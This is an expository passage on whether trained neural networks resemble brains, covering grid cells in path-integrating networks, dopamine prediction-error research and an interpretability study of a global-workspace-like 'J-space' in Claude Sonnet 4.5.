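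A simplified corridor shows why modules suit path integration. Suppose one module has three cells that take turns as the animal moves along, and another has four. At position 7, counting from 0, the active cells are number 1 in the first module and number 3 in the second, the remainders when 7 is divided by 3 and 4. One step forward activates the next cell in each module, which is number 2 in the first and number 0 in the second, where the cycle starts over. The same rule works everywhere in the corridor, and the seven cells can label 12 positions, while place cells that are each active in only one spot would need 12 cells. Cells with several randomly placed spots could also label many positions, but the animal would have to learn separately for each place which cells come next.

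Animal experiments also provide evidence that grid cells serve path integration. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, describe a study in which removing certain receptors from mice disrupted their grid cells, left other spatial cells intact, and impaired path integration. They call the behavioural evidence specific and strong. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, thought there was little direct evidence, because it is hard to separate grid cells from the rest of their brain region. Even if grid cells serve path integration, that would not show that they are necessary for it.

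### Networks that developed grids

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 recurrently connected units. At each step, a network received an animal's speed and direction and had to output the animal's x and y coordinates. Some units became grid-like, responding at several regularly arranged locations. Others responded along a wall or in stripes, as certain entorhinal cells do. The wall-related units appeared earlier in training than the grid-like ones, and the corresponding cells mature in the same order in young rats.

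In square arenas, however, the networks' lattices were rectangular, whereas those of rats are usually triangular. Grid-like units appeared only when Cueva and Wei added noise to the network and penalised high activity. They considered these constraints biologically relevant because neurons are noisy and firing uses energy.

In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a more complex network to output the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. Each simulated place cell had a preferred spot, and its activity fell off around that spot in a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve. Banino and colleagues classed 129 of the 512 units in one layer, about a quarter, as grid-like. Sorscher and colleagues later found that these units scored no higher for hexagonal symmetry than smoothed random noise, and that the network stopped tracking position when the simulated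 animal went beyond the walls of the training arena.

| Network | Required output | Grid-like units |
|---|---|---|
| Cueva and Wei | x and y coordinates | Some of 100 units, mostly rectangular in square arenas |
| Banino and colleagues | Place cells with a simple bell-shaped curve, and head-direction cells | 129 of 512 by their own count |
| Sorscher and colleagues | Place cells with an inhibitory ring | Many units, with regular hexagonal lattices |

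Sorscher and colleagues obtained much more regular hexagons from a simpler network with two important changes. The units could not have negative activity, and each simulated place cell had a *centre-surround* profile, meaning its activity dropped below the baseline in a ring around the preferred spot. *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019) had proposed a theory of why this works. Any pattern of activity over the arena is a sum of waves of different lengths. A network that has to reproduce the place cells' patterns with as little activity as possible will mostly use the waves that are strongest in those patterns.

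One way to make a centre-surround profile is to subtract a wide bump from a narrow one. The table below gives the strength of waves of various lengths for bumps with standard deviations of 1 and 2, relative to the narrow bump's total.

| Length of the wave | Single narrow bump | Narrow minus wide, equal totals | Narrow minus wide, equal heights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (uniform activity) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
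| 6.3 widths | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 3.1 widths | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2.1 widths | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With a single bump, longer waves are always stronger, so the target does not favour any particular spacing. If the target is instead the difference between a wide and a narrow bump with equal totals, the longest waves cancel and the strongest wave is about 6.5 widths long. Three waves of that length, at 60 degrees to one another, add up to a hexagonal pattern. According to the theory, requiring activity to be non-negative favours this combination. If the bumps have equal heights instead of equal totals, the wide one has four times the total of the narrow one in two dimensions, so the longest waves no longer cancel.

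This theory barely involves movement. Sorscher and colleagues obtained hexagonal units under the same conditions from a network that received place-cell activity and did no path integration. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) similarly describes grid-like units in a network without memory that navigated by vision. These units were hexagonal only when the network learned slowly and the researchers strictly limited the size of each adjustment; otherwise, the lattices were four-sided.

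### Eleven thousand networks

If path integration produces grid cells, most networks that learn to path-integrate should have them. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to test this. They varied the architecture, the type of unit, the training method and the form of the output. The arena was a square 2.2 metres across, and a network counted as path-integrating if its error was below 10 centimetres. They counted a network as having grid cells if even one unit scored high enough for hexagonal symmetry, which is a very lenient standard.

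Most of the networks learned to path-integrate, but few had even one such unit. Networks that had to output coordinates, or place cells with a simple bell-shaped curve, did not develop grid cells. Lattices depended on a particular version of the centre-surround target. The earlier papers described the target as one bump minus another of equal height, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the code used bumps with equal totals. When they trained networks on the version described in the papers, no grids formed, as the table above would suggest.

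Several further results count against the idea that the task is responsible:

- Wider simulated place cells gave wider grids, so it was the researchers who set the spacing.
- Almost every network with grids had only one module, whereas animals have several.
- When the simulated place cells had several spots of different sizes, as real place cells often do, the networks path-integrated just as well but had no grid cells.
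- In a finer search of the range where the theory allowed grids, one run did better than the networks trained on the standard target. Two runs that differed from it only in their random starting point did poorly.

The small share of networks that developed grids depends on which settings the researchers tried, so it does not estimate how likely a brain is to develop them. Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those known to produce grids, and a broader search might have found an even smaller share. But evolution may have given brains just the settings that produce grids. Dorrell and Whittington note that needing finely tuned parameters does not rule out a model, because the brain could use those parameters. More importantly, thousands of networks did the task without grid cells, which shows that path integration alone does not require them.

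One result seemed to favour the trained networks. In 2021 Aran Nayebi and colleagues reported that such networks predicted recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the encoding model was too accommodating, as in some of the language studies. They measured how many dimensions a network's activity effectively has with the formula

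(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance along one independent direction. If ten directions have equal variance the result is 10, and if one direction has nearly all the variance it is close to 1. Networks with more dimensions predicted the mice better. This is only a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge, but a regression with more independent ingredients can fit more kinds of data, whether or not any of the ingredients are grid cells.

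### The reply and the state of the dispute

In November 2022, Sorscher and colleagues responded in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They argued that the new simulations agreed entirely with their theory, because hexagonal grids emerged robustly when the theory predicted them and were absent when it did not.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) replied in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that this conceded their main point. Their objection was that the researchers had chosen an implausible target that produces grids and then presented the grids as a natural result of path integration, not that the networks needed tuning. In their view, the "unified theory" is really a theory of the waves contained in the target.

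Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the evidence that grids are robust. Sorscher and colleagues had varied the width of the simulated place cells from 11 to 13 centimetres. Schaeffer's team tested widths from 8 to 20 centimetres and found that grids appeared at some widths but not others, even in the larger networks that Sorscher's team had used. New code from Sorscher's team produced square lattices from simple bell-shaped targets, but the lattices disappeared when Schaeffer's team changed the learning rate or reduced *dropout*, the random silencing of units during training. The networks still path-integrated well.

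The disagreement is partly about presentation. In the 2023 paper by Sorscher and colleagues, the short summary on the first page describes centre-surround outputs as essential, but the first highlight on the same page mentions only path integration and nonnegative firing. Only the summary's version is defensible, but the highlight is easier to remember and repeat.

By 2026 the two sides had more in common. Dorrell and Whittington thank members of both teams for reading drafts of their review, although they also have competing models of their own. They conclude that grid cells make sense as a code that must simultaneously represent position precisely, allow path integration, and respect biological limits such as low, nonnegative firing rates.

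On this account, path integration explains why the cells form modules, not why their patterns are hexagonal. Models that only encode position can produce hexagonal units, but their lattices fall into two groups, rotated 30 degrees from each other. Adding path integration aligns the lattices. This encodes position inefficiently, because each cell in the module responds identically at two places exactly one lattice period apart. But it lets all the cells follow the same rule for each step, as in the corridor.

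Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several aligned modules of grid cells emerge as the best solution. Both models score a code no higher for further separating two positions that are already easy to tell apart. They also find that when neurons are plentiful, place cells are the best code whatever the other requirements. The task therefore explains grid cells only when combined with a limit on the number of neurons and an assumption about how other parts of the brain read the code.

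Recent models are still sensitive to details. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), networks developed grid-like units from every random starting point, but changing one setting reduced the number that met the standard criterion from 58 to 3.

Standard trained networks also appear to differ from the brain in mechanism. Models of the entorhinal cortex use conjunctive cells to shift activity in the direction of travel, and the connections experimenters have estimated from spike timing fit this scheme. In the trained-network studies that Dorrell and Whittington describe, units with striped patterns tracked movement along separate directions, and the networks could path-integrate without their grid units. A 2025 analysis by Chu and colleagues suggests that the networks then build the grid units from the striped ones because the training target rewards them. If so,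 the units look like grid cells but do not perform the same function. In the terms used earlier, the network and the brain would have similar parts without mechanistic identity.

### Dopamine and the error in a prediction

Research on dopamine took a different course. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by comparing what it receives with what it expected. The difference is the *reward prediction error*. Suppose that a mouse expects 4 microlitres of water after a tone and receives 10. The error is 10 − 4 = 6. If the learning rate is 0.1, the new expectation is

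4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.6.

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain is much like this error. The neurons fire more than usual when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Once an animal has learned that a tone predicts the reward, the neurons respond to the tone instead. The full model accounts for this shift by including changes in the reward the animal expects later.

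In the standard model, all dopamine neurons signal the same error, apart from noise. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind developed *distributional* reinforcement learning, which made programs better at video games. These programs learn how likely the various rewards are, not only their average. One way to do this uses many predictors that differ in how strongly they respond to good surprises relative to bad ones. Suppose the reward is 2 or 10 microlitres with equal probability. A balanced predictor settles at the average, 6. An optimistic predictor learns three times as fast from positive errors as from negative ones, so its expectation V settles where 3(10 − V) = V − 2, which gives V = 8. A pessimistic predictor with the opposite bias settles at 4.

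| Predictor | Expectation | Error when the reward is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 4 | +1 |
| Balanced | 6 | −1 |
| Optimistic | 8 | −3 |

Will Dabney and colleagues (2020) realised that if the brain does something similar, the same drop of water should excite some dopamine neurons and inhibit others. Each neuron should have its own *reversal point*, the amount of reward at which its response changes from a decrease to an increase. They also made a more demanding prediction, that neurons with high reversal points should respond relatively more steeply to rewards above that point than below it, and neurons with low reversal points should do the opposite. Noise in the reversal points would not produce this relationship.

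The team tested these predictions on recordings from mice that had received drops of water of seven sizes. The reversal points differed from neuron to neuron, and a neuron's reversal point in one half of the trials predicted its reversal point in the other half. The steepness of the responses varied as predicted. The team could also reconstruct the approximate distribution of rewards from the neurons' responses. Other experimenters had made the recordings for a different purpose, and nobody had known that they contained this pattern.

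Adam Lowet and colleagues (2025) found further support for this result by training mice on odours that predicted the same average reward but different amounts of variation. Neurons in the striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons, distinguished between these odours. Destroying the dopamine input disrupted information about the variation but not about the average. However, Heiko Schütt and colleagues (2024) showed that a population of neurons designed to transmit information about rewards efficiently would also have varied reversal points and slopes. So distributional learning may not be the only reason for the pattern that Dabney and colleagues correctly predicted.

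Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022) raised a more basic challenge, doubting that dopamine signals a prediction error at all. They propose that animals learn backwards from a reward, by working out which events tend to come before it, and that dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. In one experiment, they gave mice sugar water at unpredictable times. The dopamine response to it grew with experience, which the error-based models they considered did not predict.

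Later experiments have restored some support for the older theory. Lechen Qian and colleagues (2025) gave mice extra rewards between trials, which made an odour a weaker predictor of reward, and the dopamine response to the odour fell. It fell much less when a different odour signalled the extra rewards. A prediction-error model with a suitable representation of the time between trials explained both results, but the model of Jeong and colleagues did not. However, the prediction-error model's success depends on how the modeller represents that time, which leaves some of the same freedom to adjust the model that caused problems with grid cells. Jeong and colleagues also measured dopamine release from many neurons together, so their experiments do not directly test the differences between neurons that Dabney and colleagues reported.

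### Why a trained network might match single neurons

A network could solve most tasks in countless ways, just as Split and Merged solved addition differently, so it is puzzling that units in trained networks ever match individual neurons. Whittington and Dorrell's *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* argues that they often do, in areas including the visual, auditory and prefrontal cortex and the hippocampal region. It attributes this to a bias towards simple solutions in training, together with a few biological constraints that rule out most of the alternatives.

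Their main example is the constraint that firing rates cannot be negative. Suppose two units must carry two independent quantities, a and b, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each unit could carry one quantity, or the two could carry the mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Both codes contain the same information, and the average total of squared activity is 2/3 for each. If activity cannot be negative, each unit needs a constant added to it. The constant is 1 for the separate quantities but √2 for the mixtures, which can fall as low as −√2. The average total rises to about 2.67 for the separate code and 4.67 for the mixed one. Saving energy now favours giving each quantity its own unit, and an experimenter would recognise the two units as two types of cell.

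This explains how a network and a brain could have similar units without either copying the other. But the result depends on the inputs. If the possible pairs of a and b filled a disc instead of a square, the two codes would be equally efficient. Whittington and Dorrell accept that such conditions matter, and describe their thesis as "a long way from substantiated", especially in vision, where nobody knows the brain's algorithm.

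Grid cells support the argument only in part. Preventing negative activity made the activity patterns of units in Sorscher and colleagues' networks much more hexagonal. But many networks in the large survey also couldn't have negative activity, and most of these still had no grid cells. Published matches alone can't show that networks "often" match neurons, because they don't include the number of trained networks that had no matching units. The survey provides that count for grid cells.

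The two authors' papers are also hard to reconcile. The article cites path integration as a case where trained networks recover the brain's precise mechanism, in both flies and mammals. Their review of grid cells, from the same year, concludes that standard trained networks and the brain appear to use fundamentally different mechanisms. Both could be partly right if the networks and the brain store a position in a similar way but update it differently, though "precise" would then be too strong.

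The dopamine research supports a different part of the case for universal laws. Researchers wrote down a learning rule and identified one of its terms with the activity of dopamine neurons. They did not find units resembling those neurons in a trained network, so the success gives no reason to think that training tends to find the brain's solution. But the rule contains no ion channels, dendrites or precisely timed spikes, and it still led to a correct prediction about individual cells, which fits the view that a theory can ignore most biological detail. The result is also a good argument for recording single neurons, because an average over the whole population would have hidden the differences between optimistic and pessimistic cells.

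### Recovering a known result and predicting an unknown one

Researchers had known about grid cells for more than a decade when they began to find them in trained networks, so they could compare every design with a known pattern and keep those that resembled it. Ingmar Kanitscheider and Ila Fiete had earlier trained networks on difficult navigation tasks without reporting grid-like units, and their work attracted no comparable claim about what the brain must do. In Bayesian terms, a search guided by the known answer makes a match likely even if the task has little to do with it. Schaeffer and colleagues think it highly unlikely that anyone would have predicted grid cells from these networks if experimenters had not already discovered them.

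A result that was already known can support a theory if the theory could not be adjusted to fit it. Einstein's theory of gravity gained strong support from explaining an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, because he had no spare settings to adjust. A neural network has dozens, but recovering a known result with one can still be informative if researchers report which settings they tried and which failed. Researchers in the grid-cell dispute eventually used this approach to establish what path integration does explain.

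The successful predictions in grid-cell research came mainly from models that theorists wired by hand. These models implied that two grid cells in the same module should keep the same relationship to each other in every environment and even during sleep, and that the activity of a whole module should trace out a torus. Experimenters later confirmed both predictions. Theories of the best code for position have been less successful outside flat arenas. They almost always predict regular lattices in three dimensions, but when animals moved through three-dimensional spaces, their grid cells fired at irregularly scattered points.

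Cueva and Wei's network also suggested a test of this kind. Its lattices were rectangular in square arenas, and they wondered whether a rat raised in a single square enclosure would have square grids too. Hexagonal grids in such a rat would count against the network as a model of how grid cells form. Square grids would be much better evidence for it than the resemblance its designers set out to find.

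## One interpretability finding examined: the global workspace in language models

The search for a global workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5 started from a known pattern, like the search for grid cells in trained networks, but it could have failed in more ways. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) took a list of properties that global workspace theory attributes to conscious information in people. One of these properties is that people can put the information into words. The researchers searched for representations that the model could put into words, then tested whether those representations also had the other properties.

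### The theory and the human evidence

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory in 1988. He held that the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision and movement, which mostly work in parallel and have little access to one another's results. The workspace connects them. It can hold very little information at a time, but whatever enters it reaches all the processors. This is called broadcast. A person can then talk about the information, keep it in mind or plan around it. Dehaene, Naccache and the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux later linked the workspace to neurons with long-range connections, which are densest in the prefrontal cortex and a few other regions.

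Dehaene and Naccache describe two signatures of the workspace. The first is *ignition*, in which brain activity suddenly grows, spreads widely and sustains itself about a quarter of a second after a stimulus that a person notices. A stimulus too weak to notice causes only a local wave that soon dies away. At the threshold, the same stimulus can produce either response. The second signature is limited capacity. People concentrating on one thing can fail to see somebody in a gorilla suit, and people busy with one task may notice a second stimulus hundreds of milliseconds late.

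The theory is disputed even for people. The Cogitate Consortium (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested it against a rival that places consciousness mainly towards the back of the cortex. After supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions, the consortium recorded brain activity from 256 people as they looked at clearly visible pictures for varying lengths of time. As workspace theory predicts, the frontal cortex carried some information about what people saw. But it carried little about certain features of the pictures, and the second ignition that the theory predicts when a picture disappears was mostly missing. The rival theory also failed an important test, because the back of the cortex did not show the sustained synchrony that the rival requires. A defender of workspace theory could reply that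 people pay little attention to the moment a picture vanishes. Still, the theory may be wrong about the brain, so a network could match the theory perfectly without matching the brain.

### Reading an activation as words

A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position, it keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result to it. At first, the list encodes little more than the token itself. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix, W_U, to score how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. In the layers between, a person can't tell what the numbers mean just by looking at them.

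The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, translates them by measuring what difference a small change would make. Write h(ℓ, t) for the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. A slight nudge to one of its numbers slightly changes the final layer, both at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of all these sensitivities. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over 1,000 samples of text, each 128 tokens long:

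J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t), over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all samples.

To read an activation h from layer ℓ, they calculated

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ)h)),

where "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into positive values that sum to one. The output is a ranked list of the tokens that the activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later.

The averaging separates a concept from its use in a particular text. Suppose a nudge makes "spider" more likely in most texts, but also makes "eight" more likely in a text about counting legs and "silk" more likely in a text about weaving. Averaged over many texts, the effect on "spider" remains and the effects on "eight" and "silk" shrink.

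At each layer, every token has a direction called its J-lens vector. Since there are more tokens than numbers in the residual stream, combinations of these vectors can produce almost any activation, but activations that need only a few of them are unusual. The *J-space* is the set of activations that can be built from at most k J-lens vectors, without negative weights, where k is usually no more than 25. For example, if the vectors were three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, pairs of them could reach every point in the plane, but with k equal to 1, the J-space would be only three rays. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in the J-space, and the rest of the activation lies outside it.

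Older lenses give less useful readings. The logit lens applies W_U directly, as if every layer used the final layer's format, and it mostly produces noise in earlier layers. The tuned lens uses a map trained to predict the model's output, so it tends to jump to the answer. On a question about the colour of Mars, the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. (The paper numbers layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the network's depth.)

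Researchers can also use the J-lens to alter activations. In a swap, they exchange the amounts of two J-lens vectors in an activation, such as the vectors for "Spanish" and "French", and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

### Tests of the five properties

The table gives the main experiment for each property. The results are for Sonnet 4.5.

| Property | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
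| Claude can report the content | Swap the item it has chosen from a category for another | The new item was among the five likeliest answers in 88% of trials |
| Instructions control the content | Ask it to think about a topic while copying an unrelated sentence | The topic appeared in many trials, and almost never without the instruction |
| Reasoning uses the content | Swap the unstated middle step of 50 two-step questions | The answer changed to match in 70% of trials |
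| Many operations can use the same content | Make one swap under 16 different kinds of question | The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
| Routine processing does not need the content | Swap the name of a passage's language | Explicit answers changed almost every time, but the language of the continuation hardly ever did |

The first result is unsurprising, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested whether other parts of a representation could control reports just as well. They derived a vector for each concept without the lens, using the activation that followed the prompt "Tell me about [concept]." Only 6–7% of the vector's variance lay in the J-space. Swapping this component succeeded in 59% of trials, whereas an equally large swap of the remainder succeeded in 5%. When the researchers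 also stopped later layers from recreating the concept in the J-space, the latter rate fell to zero.

In the experiments on control, Claude copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while following a second instruction. When the instruction was to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" ranked first in the readout at several layers. When the instruction was to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. Telling Claude to ignore a topic made the topic less prominent than telling Claude to think about it, but more prominent than not mentioning it. People also have trouble keeping a white bear out of their thoughts when told not to think of one.

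The reasoning experiments are better evidence for a workspace. Claude completed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer became 6. The lens selects a direction because it makes Claude say "ant", which does not guarantee that the same direction makes Claude say "6". The vector for "ant" might contain a little of the vector for "6". If so, swapping 8 for 6 directly should start to work at the same depth, but the animal swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network. In a further 90 two-step questions, the researchers again derived the concepts without the lens. Swapping the concepts' J-space components changed 61% of the answers. Swapping the much larger remainder changed 28%, which fell to 6% when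 the researchers held the relevant part of the J-space fixed.

The results for flexible use are weaker. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across all trials, such swaps failed more often than they worked, unless the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Claude may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may not capture how Claude represents them.

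The Spanish passages provide the clearest evidence that some tasks depend on the workspace and others do not. After the swap to French, Claude identified the passage's language as French, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language, and gave the country's old currency as the franc instead of the peseta. Yet it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. "Spanish" was in the readout during all of these tasks, including those that the swap did not affect.

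In some routine tasks, the information is missing from the readout. For example, Claude can break lines of text at roughly the right width with no numbers in the readout. Numbers appear when someone asks how long a line is. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed one answer to that question from 46 to 65, but it did not change where Claude broke lines.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, over bands of layers of different widths. Removing them over the widest band reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but left most predictions of ordinary text unchanged. In tests on fourteen tasks, Claude still classified sentiment, judged grammar and extracted answers from a text almost as well as before. Its summaries, analogies, translations and sonnets became much worse than those of an unmodified smaller model, Haiku 4.5. Its performance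 on school mathematics fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately, presumably because the written steps held information that the J-space would otherwise have had to hold.

The contrast between flexible and automatic tasks partly describes the results after the fact. Performance fell sharply on trivia questions but not on multiple-choice questions that also test knowledge. The researchers admit that they cannot predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space, and they suggest independence from the J-space as a possible definition of "automatic" for language models. Automatic tasks would then bypass the J-space by definition, so this would not count as a successful prediction of the theory.

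### Capacity and broadcast

The J-space behaves like a workspace only between about layers 38 and 92. In earlier layers the readouts are mostly noise, and in later layers they mostly show the next token. To estimate how much the J-space holds, Gurnee and colleagues reconstructed activations from J-lens vectors, adding more until another vector improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. They typically reached that point at about 25 vectors, which accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

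Twenty-five vectors may represent fewer than 25 ideas. The researchers had Claude read lists of 80 words. If the words were unrelated, the readout contained only about six of the words read so far at any time, and only one or two in any single layer. If all the words were animals, nearly the whole list appeared once Claude had read the first few, including animals it had not reached yet. When a list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the readout within a few words. The most natural reading is that the many animal words stood for one idea, "animals".

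Dehaene and Naccache put human working memory at three or four items, which is close to the lower figures. However, a person who doesn't keep a word in mind may lose it, whereas Claude's attention mechanism can look up any earlier position in the text. Claude's limit therefore applies to what is active at one position and doesn't force it to forget the rest. The lens may also miss an idea like "sheepdog" if the vocabulary splits the word, because it has vectors only for single tokens.

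The evidence for broadcast comes from the model's weights. The part of each layer that processes one position at a time amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. A small set of attention heads, which carry information between positions, also copies J-lens vectors unusually strongly and accurately. The researchers tested these heads by injecting a concept such as "lightning" into Claude's activations and asking Claude what it detected. Disabling the top 1% of the heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce it.

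### What is missing, and how to look for it

Ignition was the hardest signature to test. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by the name of a country, and replaced the name's input vector with a blend of two countries:

(1 − α) × country B + α × country A.

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and raised α gradually from 0 to 1. In the early layers, the activation moved steadily from one country towards the other. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. For blends near the switching point, the activation ended up at one country in some sentences and at the other in others.

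This abrupt switch resembles the brain's response at threshold, but it is only part of ignition. In experiments on people, a weak stimulus may fail to enter the workspace, whereas these inputs always contained some country. The switch also appeared in the whole activation, although it was somewhat sharper in the J-space. Choosing one country would help a model produce sensible text about either Japan or Peru, whether or not it has a workspace.

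| Feature of the theory | Evidence in Claude |
|---|---|
| Separate specialised modules | Not shown |
| Broadcast through recurrent loops | Wide influence on later layers and positions, with no loops in a forward pass |
| Limited capacity | About 25 vectors, but apparently only a few separate ideas |
| Competition for entry | New topics displace old ones, and two tasks interfere moderately |
| Ignition | Abrupt choice between two interpretations; no test yet with stimuli that range from too weak to clear |

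The lack of loops may matter less than it seems. In one forward pass, which produces one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. But a 20-layer network can do anything a recurrent network does in 20 steps, by using one layer for each step. Claude also reads its own output, so it can continue a calculation by writing down the intermediate results. Still, a brain can keep developing a thought without saying anything, while Claude has a fixed number of layers before it produces a token.

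Dehaene and Naccache proposed several further tests, most of them adapted from research on people:

- **Graded images:** Show a model pictures of increasing contrast. Representations in the J-space should switch on suddenly, whereas those in earlier layers should grow steadily.
- **Two tasks at once:** If the workspace is a bottleneck, one task should get in the way of another. Later analyses found that holding a concept in mind moderately impaired Claude's mental arithmetic.
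- **Local and global patterns:** After AAAA, the letter B is a surprise. If every sequence so far has been AAAAB, another A would break the overall pattern. People detect the local surprise even in sleep and coma, but need to be conscious to notice the overall pattern.
- **Gaps in time:** People can learn that one event predicts another without being aware of it if the two overlap, but not if a second or two separates them. In a preliminary version for Claude, the first word of a list determined the last. Suppressing the J-space impaired prediction of the last word when there were other words in between, but not when there were none.
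- **Avoiding an obvious answer:** A passage about croissants and the Louvre implies France. When Claude had to name a different country, removing the vector for "France" from the earlier workspace layers made it name France about five times as often. The same removal barely affected its ability to name France on request.
- **Confidence and errors:** Check whether the J-space represents how sure the model is, when it has made a mistake, and what it does not know.

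The croissant test is especially informative. If the vector for "France" did nothing but make Claude say "France", removing it could only make Claude give that answer less often. Removing it in later layers did make Claude say "France" less often.

### A workspace or a shared format?

In the same set of commentaries, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues separate three increasingly strong claims. The first is that the model has a *privileged set* of representations that it can report, control and use flexibly. The second is that these form a *privileged stream*, so that the same mechanisms govern what enters it and how it affects everything else. The third is that the stream is a workspace as global workspace theory describes it, with modules, a bottleneck, broadcast to every module, and current contents that influence what enters next.

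They find strong support for the privileged set. They see signs of a stream but are not convinced, and they think the evidence doesn't establish the full workspace, although they don't object to the name. They doubt the stream because some representations might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with writing, with little connecting the two groups. Both groups could still appear in the J-lens, because it picks out whatever promotes future words, and this selection could also explain their wide influence. The attention heads that copy J-lens vectors are evidence of a common mechanism, but the published scores are averages, and the heads may carry only parts of the J-space. No one yet knows how information gets into the J-space.

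The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gives a simpler account. To calculate (3 + 4) × 2 without writing anything down, a model must store 7 somewhere, and the residual stream is the only route from one layer to the next. The model also needs to store facts. When a text mentions Michael Jordan, it retrieves "basketball" at his name, whether or not his sport comes up later. Many circuits may need that fact, so it makes sense for them all to use the same direction for "basketball", much as programmers agree on a format for passing data between parts of a program. Some of those circuits output the word, which would explain why a lens based on words can find the direction.

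A shared format can greatly reduce how much a model has to learn. Suppose 20 circuits produce results and 30 circuits use them. If every pair had its own format, the model would have to learn 600 formats. With a shared format, each circuit needs only one translation into or out of it, for a total of 50. A result that only one circuit uses doesn't need the shared format, which would explain why line lengths are usually not in the J-space.

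The shared-format account predicts most of the results in the first table without needing modules, competition or ignition. Results that both accounts predict cannot favour the workspace over the shared format. Results on ignition, competition and unified control of entry could, but the evidence there is thinnest. Nanda finds the evidence for what he calls a working memory overwhelming, but takes no strong position on the comparison with a global workspace.

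A shared format might be a universal feature of systems that calculate in several steps. Although it is efficient, other arrangements are possible, as Nanda acknowledges. It would also not be specific to intelligence, because a pocket calculator stores intermediate results in a common format that many operations can read, and can display them.

Nanda and two students also tried to replicate the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company, with a lens based on 25 text samples. The results were mixed:

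| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping what the model reports | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a topic in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Division of the layers into blocks | Four or five overlapping bands, less clear than in Claude |
| Concepts shared between languages | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step |
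| Planning rhymes, and arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda considers the core claims replicated. He suspects that the failures came from mistakes in the experiments or from Qwen's weaker abilities, and that the two-step questions were too easy. Qwen may represent Paris as something like "France" plus "capital city", in which case swapping the country would change the capital without any intermediate step. These explanations are reasonable, but the multi-step reasoning experiments, which impressed him most in Claude, have the least secure results in Qwen.

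### Is the result built into the method?

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who works on theories of consciousness, objects to the method in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, a post on his blog The Intrinsic Perspective. He is mainly concerned with the use of such findings as evidence of consciousness, but his objection also applies to the claim about a workspace. The J-lens measures how strongly an activation influences future words. A researcher who defines the workspace by what a model can report, and then looks for it with a measure of what the model can report, is almost certain to find it. Hoel thinks reasoning and generalisation naturally accompany reportability, so he thinks the further tests add little. He notes that even the logit lens, a still more direct measure of output, finds much of the same structure.

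The swap experiments are a good reply to part of this objection. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the J-space changed the number of legs Claude gave, when it could have changed only which animal Claude named. The Spanish passages show that a representation Claude can report doesn't always play such a role, since changing the vector for "Spanish" makes no difference to how Claude continues the text. Butlin and colleagues likewise say that nobody could have taken the J-space's range of effects for granted.

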